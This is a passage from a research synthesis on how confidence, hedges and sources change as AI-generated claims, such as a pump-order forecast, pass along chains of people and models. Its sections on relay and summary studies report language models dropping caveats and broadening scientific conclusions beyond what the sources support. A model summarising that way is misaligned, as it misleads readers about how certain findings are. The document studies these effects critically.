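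The second study seems to contradict the first. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, and scored each text's assertiveness from 0 to 10. The texts ranged from very hedged ("speculative", "tentative") to extremely assertive ("mathematical fact"). If models only remove doubt, all ten texts should have become more assertive.

| Starting text | Assertiveness at the start | Change after 100 relays |
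|---|---|---|
| Four most hedged | 2.4 to 4.1 | Up by 0.5 to 1.8 |
| Five most assertive | 5.8 to 7.2 | Down by 1.3 to 2.6 |

The model made the cautious texts more assertive and toned down the most assertive ones. All ten texts ended near 4.4, and the gap between the most and least assertive shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6.

The two results are compatible because the first study counted whether particular hedges survived, while the second scored the tone of the whole text. A model asked for the important parts can cut words like "tentative" and "undeniably" because they are additions to the claim. Cutting them would move both cautious and emphatic texts towards the tone of a plain statement. Ghafouri and Ferrara think the model also added some caution to the boldest texts. A summary can therefore sound reasonably moderate even if it has dropped an important "likely".

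The result is similar to that of the voice messages. Human retellers and AI relays both brought strong and weak claims closer together, though one experiment measured listeners' beliefs and the other measured wording. Someone at the end of either chain would find it hard to tell which claims started as guesses.

Competing considerations can also express doubt, and these were often lost too. In a third study, the starting text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data and said that every approach had drawbacks. After 100 relays, the texts kept fewer than one of the three views on average, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. In a fourth study, texts containing four arguments on a policy question kept 25% of the content of the stronger arguments and 14% of the weaker ones. The pump model's assumption about the contracts is a minor point that could be lost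 in the same way, even though the forecast may depend on it.

People who read the relayed texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and found them less balanced. Relaying may therefore have made readers more willing to believe a claim while removing material that would have helped them judge it.

These results come from one model and one instruction, and an instruction to keep every caveat might have given different results. The first study tracked only two hedges in one article, so its half-life of one relay is rough. Few real documents pass through 100 models in a row, but the early losses are relevant to much shorter chains. All the relays were AI, so the studies can't show what happens when people and models take turns, for example when a manager edits an AI summary of an analyst's memo and a director has another model shorten it again.

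### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can overstate a claim without removing any hedges. Suppose a study reports that a drug "reduced pain in 200 adults under 50". A summary might say that the drug "reduces pain". That claim covers children, older people and everyone else outside the trial, even though the original contained no "may" or "possibly" to remove.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this kind of overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten language models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They counted changes such as turning a past result into a general truth in the present tense, or a description into a recommendation. Summaries from most of the models contained broader conclusions than the original texts, even when the models were told to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to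 73% of cases.

The AI summaries also had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries written by people. The ratio between the actual rates is smaller than that. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.85 would give a rate of about 55% for the AI summaries.

This is a single link, from a scientific text to its summary, and a reader could still check the original. The next person in the chain may have only the summary. If an analyst asks a model for research on pump demand, the model may answer "maintenance contracts increase repeat orders" when the original study made that claim about only one country or one type of customer. A careful analyst could quote the answer exactly and still pass on a claim that is too broad. A reminder to preserve hedges wouldn't help, because the sentence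 the analyst received had none.

The models in that test date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Current models may still have the problem, however, because the newer models in the test tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones.

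## How the AI drops out as the named source

The analyst in the pump example wrote the memo "with AI support", and the manager's page credited the figure to the planning team. People had already dropped most of the AI's doubts as they passed the figure on, and without the model's name, the director has no way to find them.

The director can't look up the model's track record and will instead rely on the planning team's record on other forecasts. The prompt is also gone, so nobody can see whether the analyst asked how many pumps customers would order or why orders would keep rising. The page doesn't show whether anyone compared 155 with the order books. If the forecast fails, the director will probably think less of the planning team and learn nothing about the model.

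Sometimes the analyst couldn't answer these questions either. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) call it "provenance opacity" when workers can't reconstruct the reasoning behind AI-assisted work. They analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found this in 45% of them, and in 75% of those with scientists. Scientists mostly described resisting it, for example by checking every reference. These shares are rough, because a language model coded the interviews and two human coders agreed with it only weakly on this category, counting more cases than it did.

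The same interviews suggest that using AI also hides workers' uncertainty. This came up in 30% of interviews, and in 93% of those, the workers created or allowed a false impression of certainty, for example by using AI to cover gaps in their knowledge.

### Deferring to a source without naming it

Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, designed an experiment in which naming the source was the obvious way to persuade someone. They asked 299 people in the US and 304 in Japan to judge which squiggly line was longer in each of ten pairs. After each judgment, participants saw an answer supposedly from earlier participants and were allowed to change their own. For each of the first nine pairs, they then learned the correct answer.

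The researchers had invented the earlier participants and made them trustworthy. One group saw answers from a person who was always right. Another saw answers from a person who was sometimes wrong, but only when unsure. A third saw answers from seven people, and the majority was always right.

The tenth pair was deceptive, and 78% of the Americans and 87% of the Japanese got it wrong at first. Most of them then switched to the source's correct answer, except in the Japanese group with the confident source, which had paid little attention to how sure the source was. Before learning whether they were right, participants wrote an argument to persuade the next person. They could earn a bonus if that person answered correctly or, in another version, adopted their answer.

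Among people who had switched because of the source, more than half mentioned it in only one group, the Americans who had followed the seven-person majority (57%). The reported odds imply about 25% for the equivalent Japanese group. Some participants (24% in the US and 11% in Japan) argued from the appearance of the lines, although they had originally seen the other line as longer. A few may have looked again and noticed something new, but the source was what first changed their minds.

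Mercier and colleagues also describe an experiment by Claidière and colleagues in which the experimenters told participants the correct answer to a logic problem. When these participants tried to convince someone else, none mentioned where the answer came from, and they made up bad arguments for it.

An analyst who did the same would write that orders have risen for three years, when the real reason for raising the figure from 150 to 155 was a model's estimate of 163. The director might check the order history, find that orders did rise, and trust the figure more without having tested the estimate behind it.

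In a second experiment, with 306 Americans and 304 Japanese, new participants judged the first nine pairs of the same lines without any outside answers. On the tenth pair, they read an argument that did name the source and described its record, for example that it had been right on all nine earlier pairs. Reading about the record persuaded fewer people than seeing it had. For the always-right source and the majority, the odds of switching were 65% lower in the US and 92% lower in Japan. If 80% of people had switched after watching a source, those reductions would mean that about 59% in the US and 25% in Japan switched after reading about it.

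This result is evidence against the idea that a claim gains authority as people pass it on. If the analyst names the model and describes its excellent record, the director will probably find the claim less convincing than the analyst did. The claim can still gain authority if a name the director already trusts replaces the model's.

The drop may have come from reading about a record rather than watching it, or from doubts that the writer was telling the truth. The experiment also didn't compare arguments that named the source with arguments that left it out, so it can't show whether leaving it out weakened people's case.

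### Taking credit for the answer

People may leave out a source to improve their reputation. *It's my idea! Reputation management and idea appropriation* (Altay, Majima and Mercier, 2020) reports six online experiments with 2,811 English and Japanese participants, which found that sharing valuable ideas makes people seem more competent, especially if they present the ideas as their own. An analyst who writes "we expect 155" may therefore look more capable than one who writes "the model expects 163".

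Mercier and colleagues suggest this motive for their own results but didn't test it. Their participants wrote to strangers, and the bonus for the argument depended only on the next person's answer, so they had little to gain by looking clever. They may not have thought to mention the source. In a study by Graeber and colleagues, people who retold forecasts knew how reliable the forecasts were but rarely mentioned it without a reminder, and the same could happen with sources.

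Taking credit is risky if others find out. Silver and Shaw report in *No Harm, Still Foul* that people condemned plagiarism even when they agreed it was harmless, and even when the idea's original author benefited. They objected to the plagiarist gaining an unearned reputation. The analyst therefore couldn't count on the excuse that a language model has no use for the credit.

### The price of admitting to AI use

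People who name an AI as their source risk further damage to their reputation. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust in these experiments fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors learned that a firm had used it in advertisements, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Trust still fell when people said that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had only done the proofreading.

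In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to three impressions that aren't directly about whether the answer is right. The person seems to work in a less normal way, to be less committed to the job, and to put less of their own judgment into the work.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found in four experiments with 4,439 participants that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. In a hiring task from their *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had reviewers assess identical code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used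 AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The penalty depends partly on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that using AI for technical work such as coding or scheduling attracts far less criticism than using it for social tasks. Reif and colleagues also found that negative impressions weakened when AI seemed useful for the task, according to eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*. A pump forecast is technical, so the analyst may face a smaller penalty than a manager who uses AI to write a condolence note.

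In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested how workers respond to the risk of being judged. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get a better-paid second job. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

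Workers switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time when the evaluator could see their reliance on it, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator couldn't. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers relied less on the AI even though they knew that evaluators were told to consider only how accurate a worker would be on the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track record didn't help.

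The freelancers were mainly worried about seeming unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose whether their public feedback should highlight their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show how much they had used AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. Workers rehired for the second job rated other workers. They earned more by picking accurate partners, but they still penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. If analysts share this worry, they have a reason both to leave out the model and to state the forecast firmly.

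### How often people keep quiet

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work, and the most common practice was to disclose it only if a client asked. Clients generally preferred to be told without having to ask.

Much of this silence doesn't seem to be deliberate deception. Nearly two thirds of the workers believed that clients could usually recognise AI-assisted work, and one took a client's silence as permission. But clients rated their ability to recognise it at only 3.1 out of 5. An analyst may similarly assume that everyone in the office knows the forecasts come from a model.

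Fear also plays a part in hiding AI use. Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, surveyed 564 employees of consulting and professional-service firms in Türkiye. People who worried about disclosure, or about seeming less competent, reported more hidden use, while those with adequate official AI tools reported less. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that fear caused the hiding. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others would tell colleagues but not clients, so the model's name would disappear when the work leaves the firm.

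Hidden AI use is hard to measure by asking people. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40% less AI use for themselves than for others. Some of that gap may come from people overestimating how much others use AI.

### Whether a human name adds weight

Removing the model's name doesn't necessarily give the forecast more authority. Experiments that put different labels on identical advice don't support a simple rule that people trust human advice more than AI advice.

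Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked participants how many people were in a photograph, then showed them a suggested number that was said to come from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first of three experiments, the weight of advice was about 0.11 higher with the algorithm label, and the difference grew on harder photographs. The later experiments found smaller differences in the same direction. However, when the suggestion was twice the true number, the weight fell more with the algorithm label (by more than 0.14) than with the crowd label (by 0.11).

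*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) compared four tasks. All the advice was based on the average answer of about 50 people, but half the participants thought it came from an AI. The researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. The table shows who participants expected to be better at each task and how many percentage points the participants' own accuracy rose after advice.

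| Task | Expected to be better | Gain with human label | Gain with AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI (67% of participants) | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Recognising a city | AI (62%) | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Predicting income | AI (66%) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Spotting sarcasm | Human (80%) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Participants changed their answers more often with the AI label on the first three tasks and with the human label on sarcasm, depending on who they thought was good at the task. Following advice labeled as human more often didn't improve their accuracy on sarcasm, because the advice was wrong on more of those questions. Once people had decided to use the advice, the label made little difference to how far they changed their answers.

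Forecasting pump orders is more like predicting income than spotting sarcasm, so these results suggest that readers could give more weight to "the model says 163" than to "someone says 163". But both experiments compared AI with ordinary people, and the director is reading the work of a team whose job is to make forecasts. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, an "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable and raised ratings of the message compared with no label. A human name may add weight mainly when it belongs to a recognised expert. None of these experiments compared a model with a colleague the reader knows, the comparison that matters most in an office.

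People's ratings of an advisor also don't always predict what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ. The chatbot and the humans wrote their own messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

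The label experiments measure how people judge an AI's advice, while the penalties for disclosure reflect how they judge the person who used it, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A director could trust a model's forecast and still think less of the analyst who relied on it. Naming the model would then help the director but hurt the analyst, so the analyst, who knows where the forecast came from, has the least reason to say so.

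### Making disclosure worth the cost

Organisations can leave disclosure to the individual, require it, or try to make AI use seem normal, as Schilke and Reimann explain in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). They found that a disclosure rule doesn't remove the penalty, because trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, which gives people a reason to obey a rule, but only if they are likely to be caught. For someone who cares only about being trusted, hiding pays when:

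chance of exposure × trust lost if exposed < trust lost by disclosing

If people lose twice as much trust when their AI use is exposed as when they disclose it, hiding it loses them less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. The freelance platforms that Hwang and colleagues studied had no tools for detecting AI use. A pump forecast is even harder to trace to an AI, because a number has no writing style.

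Rules against using AI may also reduce disclosure where readers most want it. Hwang and colleagues found that workers disclosed more readily under policies that encouraged AI, while clients more often demanded disclosure under policies that discouraged or banned it.

A label that reads only "AI-assisted" would give the director very little information. A more useful one would name the model, list the question and the main assumptions, and describe what the analyst changed and checked. For the pump forecast, it might include the model's figure of 163 if both contracts renew, and note that the analyst lowered it to 155 without checking the contracts. More detail may not always help the writer, though. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI labels on news articles, found that not every disclosure reduced trust, but that readers' wish for transparency could conflict with their trust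 in the content.

Van Nuenen and colleagues argue against requiring everyone to disclose all AI use to everyone. They think organisations should decide which parts of a person's involvement others must be able to inspect, and who needs to inspect them. A company could keep the prompt and the model's answer in a file linked to the forecast, so the director could open it before making an expensive decision. Almog's results suggest keeping such records about forecasts rather than scoring how much each employee relies on AI, since visible scores made workers reject good advice. None of these studies tested such a file.

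If such a file existed, it should probably include the model's earlier forecasts next to the actual orders. In experiments by Mercier and colleagues, watching a source get nine answers right persuaded people more than reading that it had. Seeing the model's misses might make a director more cautious in the same way.

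## When confidence fades along a chain and when it grows

If the analyst, the manager and the director all discount the figure they receive, the model's 163 will have little influence on the production budget. It could have much more if the director hears the figure from planning, sales and purchasing, and all three have asked the same model.

### How fast a model's influence fades

If everyone in a chain starts with an estimate of their own and gives weight w to the figure they receive, each person's result is:

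new estimate = w × figure received + (1 − w) × own estimate

The first person's new estimate contains a share w of the model's answer. The next person takes a share w of that estimate, so w × w of the model's answer remains. After n people:

model's share = w^n

| Weight each person gives | After one person | After two | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
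| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

If each person gives the advice they receive a weight of 0.3, which is typical of judge-advisor experiments, almost none of the model's influence remains after three people. With a weight of 0.9, most of it remains after five.

When people use different weights, the model's share of the final figure is the product of those weights. The analyst gave the model a weight of 0.38. If the manager and the director had no estimates of their own and adopted the analyst's figure of 155 unchanged, the model's share is 0.38 × 1 × 1, or 38%. If they had also started from 150 and used the analyst's weight, the manager's figure would have been about 152 and the director's about 151.

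The formula gives an average, which can hide what happens in any one chain. If 30% of people adopt the advice whole and 70% ignore it, the average weight is again 0.3, but about one in 37 three-person chains delivers the model's answer intact and the rest deliver none of it. The formula also tracks only the figure, not how confidently people state it, so a memo whose figure gives the model's estimate 3% of the weight can still sound completely sure.

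### Six people and a screen of moving dots

Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory*, tested how far one person's good judgment spreads along a chain of people. Participants watched 50 dots on a screen, some drifting in roughly the same direction and the rest moving at random, and set an arrow to show the common direction. They then saw the previous person's final answer and could change their own before it went to the next person. Twenty chains of six people each completed 15 rounds, and everyone saw the correct direction after every round.

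The first person saw an easy version of the picture, in which half the dots moved together, while only 5% did in the version everyone else saw. The others would therefore all have done better by copying the first person's answers. The second person's accuracy approached the first's after about two rounds, the third's after four and the fourth's after about eight. The fifth and sixth people rarely benefited.

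The researchers explain this short reach by a combination of imprecise copying and harsh judgment of other people's mistakes. In the model they fitted to their data, each person keeps a running score of the person before them, with errors in degrees:

new score = old score + own error − 2 × predecessor's error

People ignore their predecessor while the predecessor's score is below 15, compromise when it is between 15 and 55, and copy when it is above 55. Suppose someone's own guesses are usually wrong by 60 degrees. A predecessor who is wrong by 10 degrees gains 40 points a round (60 − 2 × 10) and passes 55 in the second round. A predecessor who is wrong by 30 degrees gains nothing (60 − 2 × 30 = 0), despite being twice as accurate as the person judging them.

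In a chain, this harshness causes growing delays. The second person answers badly until they start copying the first, and meanwhile the third person forms a poor opinion of the second. In simulations with imprecise copying alone, the first person's influence travelled about ten links. Adding the harsh scoring cut this to three or four. Each further link took almost three times as long to reach as the one before, so even 100 rounds barely extended the range.

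People in an office might copy each other less or more than the participants in this experiment did. A single memo is more like the first round than the fifteenth, and in a separate experiment with pairs, 72% of participants ignored a better-placed partner's first answer, while 85% copied that partner by the last round. But everyone in the chains had watched the dots and had a view to defend, while a director reading about pumps may have none. Participants also gave only a direction, so the experiment shows how far good answers travelled but not how anyone's confidence changed.

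*Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015), a field study, found a similarly short reach. In an online game, 789 students at an American university could win cinema tickets by answering three two-choice questions about an imaginary treasure. Each student received a suggested answer to each question, which was right 55% of the time, and had four days to talk to others. A direct conversation partner's suggestion had about 40% as much influence on a student's final answer as the student's own suggestion, and a suggestion from the partner's partner had about 10%. Suggestions from further away had little or no effect. If people had passed on every suggestion and the only loss had come from listeners discounting what they heard, the partner's partner's suggestion should have had about 16% as much influence (0.4 × 0.4). The observed 10% fits the researchers' finding that people did not always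 pass on what they had heard.

### When the surest person replaces the answer

Instead of blending estimates, someone who is unsure may forward an answer unchanged, while someone who is sure may replace it with their own. In *Can Simple Transmission Chains Foster Collective Intelligence in Binary-Choice Tasks?*, Moussaïd and Yahosseini (2016) simulated chains of this kind, in which a person's confidence determines whether they can change the answer.

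In their main example, 60% of people would answer a two-choice question correctly on their own, and those who are right tend to be surer. The assumed spread of confidence implies that, with a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 93% of the people who are right are sure enough to impose their answer, compared with 32% of those who are wrong. The share of imposed answers that are right is then:

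0.6 × 0.93 / (0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.32) = 0.81

In a long chain, the final answer nearly always comes from someone who passed the threshold, so it is right about 81% of the time. A chain can be more accurate than its members if their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. If people who are wrong become as sure as people who are right, the chain's accuracy falls back to 60%.

AI advice can weaken the filter in this way because it can make people more confident but less accurate, as in the experiments with film questions. A person affected like this would probably overwrite a colleague's correct answer, and the error would remain until another confident person corrected it. The order of people in the chain also matters, because the last person whose confidence is above the threshold decides the outcome.

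Moussaïd and Yahosseini also applied their method to two sets of real decisions and found that conditions in which a chain beats majority voting were rare. They used people's separate answers to calculate what chains would have produced, rather than observing people pass answers on. Their simulated people forward only an answer, so nobody can learn how sure the previous person was.

### An illustration of how repetition adds up

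The numbers in this illustration are invented. A model says that it is 90% sure of an answer, but such answers are right only 70% of the time. A reader who has no idea either way starts at 50% and gives the model's log odds a weight of 0.3:

1. The log odds of 90% are ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.
2. The reader counts 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.66.
3. This corresponds to odds of e^0.66, or about 1.93 to 1.
4. The reader's belief is 1.93 / 2.93 = 66%.

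The reader ended up close to the correct 70% without knowing anything about the model's record, because their discounting happened to offset its overconfidence. A weight of 0.39 would have given exactly 70%. But the fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave an AI's log odds a weight of about 0.8, which would leave this reader at 85%.

Now suppose that several colleagues have asked the same model, each has sensibly settled on 70%, and each reports this to a director. A director who treats the reports as independent will multiply their odds:

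| Reports | Combined odds | Director's belief |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 | 2.33 / 3.33 = 70% |
| Two | 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44 | 5.44 / 6.44 = 84% |
| Three | 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 12.7 | 12.7 / 13.7 = 93% |

The correct belief is still 70%, because the second and third reports contain no new evidence. Nobody exaggerated, and each colleague was well calibrated, so the overconfidence comes entirely from how the director combined the reports.

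Discounting gives only limited protection against this. If three colleagues pass on the model's original 90% and the director weights each report by 0.3, the log-odds add up to 3 × 0.66 = 1.98. That gives odds of 7.2 to 1, or a belief of 88%, so repetition restores nearly all the confidence that discounting removed.

The model's influence on the final estimate depends on how people are arranged as well as how many there are. If three people in a line each give the previous figure a weight of 0.3, the model's estimate has a weight of 2.7% in the last person's estimate. If three people side by side each give the model's estimate a weight of 0.3 and the director averages their estimates, its weight in the average is 30%. Adding more colleagues side by side evens out their individual errors but doesn't reduce the model's share.

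Reports usually overlap only partly. If the sales department has also called its largest customers, its agreement with planning deserves some extra weight. Even matching answers from one model can provide a little evidence, because its guesses tend to vary.

### Four articles with one expert behind them

Experiments suggest that many people count repeated sources as if they were separate. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic claim from 0 to 100.

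The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the comparison group. Each row comes from a new experiment with 240 people.

| Topic and version | Four separate sources | One source, four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, news articles | 15 points | 13 points |
| Swedish tax policy, student essays | 12 points | 11 points |
| Japan's economy, after naming the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
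| A bear on a school campus | 23 points | 4 points (could be chance) |

Inattention doesn't explain the results. Most participants could pick out the experts they had read about, and the pattern held among those who identified all of them. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. When they then read the articles, four separate sources raised their ratings by 20 points and one repeated source raised them by 14, a difference that could be due to chance. But the groups were small, so some of these participants may have discounted the repeated source a little.

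People did discount repetition in the bear example, where four reports from one eyewitness are clearly still one sighting. An economic forecast requires interpretation, and Yousif and colleagues point out that readers may assume journalists checked the expert before citing them. If four journalists choose the same expert, that is some evidence that the expert is good. A pump forecast is more like the economic forecast than the bear sighting, but three departments may use the same model only because the company bought a licence, without checking it themselves.

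People also seem better at telling independent evidence from repetition when they understand how the evidence arose. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes an experiment in which Connor Desai, Hayes and their colleagues showed people tweets about election polls. Participants found several polls more convincing than one repeated poll when they understood that the pollsters had collected their data independently.

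### What happens when reports overlap

Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) studied overlapping numerical reports, which makes the size of the error easy to calculate. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from the signals of four equally reliable computers. They saw computer A's signal directly. Three intermediaries each averaged A's signal with that of another computer and reported only the average.

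In one round, the computers' signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. Participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. To find the hidden signals, they had to double each intermediary's report and subtract 12, so a report of 10.5 meant a signal of 9. The median answer was 9.2, compared with about 8 in a control group that saw the original signals.

Computer A should have counted for a quarter of the estimate, but in a plain average of the four reports it counts for (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 62.5%. With nine intermediaries, it would count for 55% when it should count for 10%. A director who collects many opinions that each give one model half the weight has the same problem, and asking more people widens the gap between the model's actual and proper share.

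Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's answers on a scale where 0 means a full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. The median was 0.68, and tripling the stakes left it almost unchanged at 0.65. A statistical model that divided participants into two types put 17% of them close to 0 and 83% around 0.79. Participants did not improve over the ten rounds, though they received no feedback between rounds. In a version where people traded assets whose value they had to estimate, the median was 0.69, so contact with other traders did not eliminate the error either.

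The researchers told one group to think carefully about what the intermediaries do and what this implies for their reports. This hint didn't explain the calculation, but it almost eliminated the error, with a median of 0.09. Explicit advice to work out the computers' original signals brought the median to 0. Most people were evidently capable of the arithmetic but hadn't noticed it was needed. Reminders had a similar effect on people who retold forecasts in a study by Graeber and colleagues.

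This experiment measured people's estimates, not their confidence in them. Enke and Zimmermann show that, in theory, someone who ignores the overlap between reports makes a worse estimate and also overrates its precision. If one of two reports is half copied from the other, that person's typical error is about 12% larger than they believe.

### More confidence in less accurate answers

Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) measured participants' confidence in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the paper and gives the main details. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw three other people's estimates and then revised their own. Half the time, the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. The rest of the time, they came from the estimates in the pool closest to the participant's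 own, and a heading on the screen stated this.

Estimates chosen because they are close to a person's own provide little information, since a large pool will usually contain some people who agree with almost anybody. Participants in a study by Yaniv and colleagues still became more confident after seeing such estimates, but not after seeing randomly chosen ones. They also bet on their final answers more often after seeing the close estimates (58% of the time, compared with 42% after the random ones), even though their judgments were more accurate after the random estimates.

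An analyst could create the same false comfort by asking a model and then checking with colleagues who use it too. The colleagues' figures will be close to the analyst's because they all started from the model's figure. This is an inference, since the experiment selected opinions that agreed and did not give the advisors a common source.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has suggested that people's habit of treating a group of advisors almost like a single advisor may protect them when the advisors have all heard the same thing. In a published discussion of their paper *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel replied that their evidence suggests otherwise. Their participants gave too little weight to independent opinions that conflicted and too much to dependent opinions that agreed. A habit of discounting all groups equally wouldn't produce that difference.

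### Students who kept track of their sources

The treasure hunt is the best reason to doubt that false corroboration is inevitable. If students had counted the same suggestion twice when it reached them by two routes, people with more routes to a student should have had more influence on that student. Mobius and colleagues found no such increase for direct conversation partners. They found one for partners' partners, but attribute it to messages getting lost. If each go-between passes on a suggestion half the time, it has a 50% chance of arriving when there is one route and a 75% chance when there are two, so extra routes add influence even if nobody counts anything twice.

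After allowing for lost messages, the researchers estimated double-counting at close to zero. They think students probably attached a name to each suggestion, so that someone who heard Anna's answer from both Ben and Carla knew it was one answer. Other researchers had found double-counting in laboratory experiments where participants could exchange guesses but not names.

Students in the game also heard few messages, so they could easily keep them apart. Mobius and colleagues suspect that double-counting is worst on the subjects people discuss most, because there are too many reports to trace. An office forecast may involve few reports, but the model's name often disappears at the first link. Even a director who tracks names as carefully as the students did will then record planning, sales and purchasing as three separate sources, because none of them mentions the model.

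### Several AIs in agreement

People can also collect apparently separate opinions by asking several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants advice from one, three or five AI advisors on 50 yes-or-no predictions. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each advisor was a small statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

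People were slightly more accurate with three advisors than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisors did not improve accuracy further. Whether the advisors agreed had a much larger effect on whose answer people chose, as the table shows for panels of three.

| Task | Kept a right answer, all three AIs wrong | Kept a right answer, two AIs wrong | Switched to a right answer, all three AIs right | Switched to a right answer, two AIs right |
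|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Speed dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more willing to defend a correct answer, but it also made them slower to accept a correction. Following a unanimous panel was often reasonable, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. How often a unanimous panel is right depends on whether its advisors make different mistakes. All the advisors in this study learned from the same 500 cases, and participants could not judge how independent the advisors were.

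Confidence rose after advice in most groups, but by similar amounts whether people had one, three or five AI advisors. On the income task, average confidence among people with five advisors rose from 3.9 to 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 6, far less than the illustration with the director would predict. But these averages combine unanimous and divided panels, so they could hide a larger rise when all the advisors agreed.

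The advisors in this experiment were different models, but two office assistants with different names may run on the same one. Their agreement would then be even weaker evidence that they are right. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test whether people would discount such agreement if they knew the assistants shared a model.

### Conditions that favour each outcome

| Condition | Influence and confidence tend to fade | Influence and confidence tend to grow |
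|---|---|---|
| Own estimates | Each person makes one before reading | People have no view of their own |
| Feedback | Results soon expose the model's errors | Results come late or never |
| Sources | Each report names the model | Reports name only colleagues or departments |
| Models | People in a line discount one model's answer | Several people ask one model and report separately |

The evidence is strongest for people's own estimates, which explain both the low weight given to advice in judge-advisor experiments and how soon influence faded along the dot chains. Feedback can increase or reduce influence, depending on how accurate the source is. It helped the well-placed first person's answers spread in the dot experiment, and it would help an accurate model's answers spread too. It should limit the spread of an overconfident model's answers, although some of the unsure students who argued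 with GPT-4.5 kept following it after watching it fail.

The evidence on sources comes from people who exchanged human answers or read articles that cited human experts. Applying it to AI is an inference, as are most claims about shared models. Naming the model also does little to prevent double counting unless readers think about what the shared name implies. Participants in the articles experiment knew that the sources were the same and still counted them separately.

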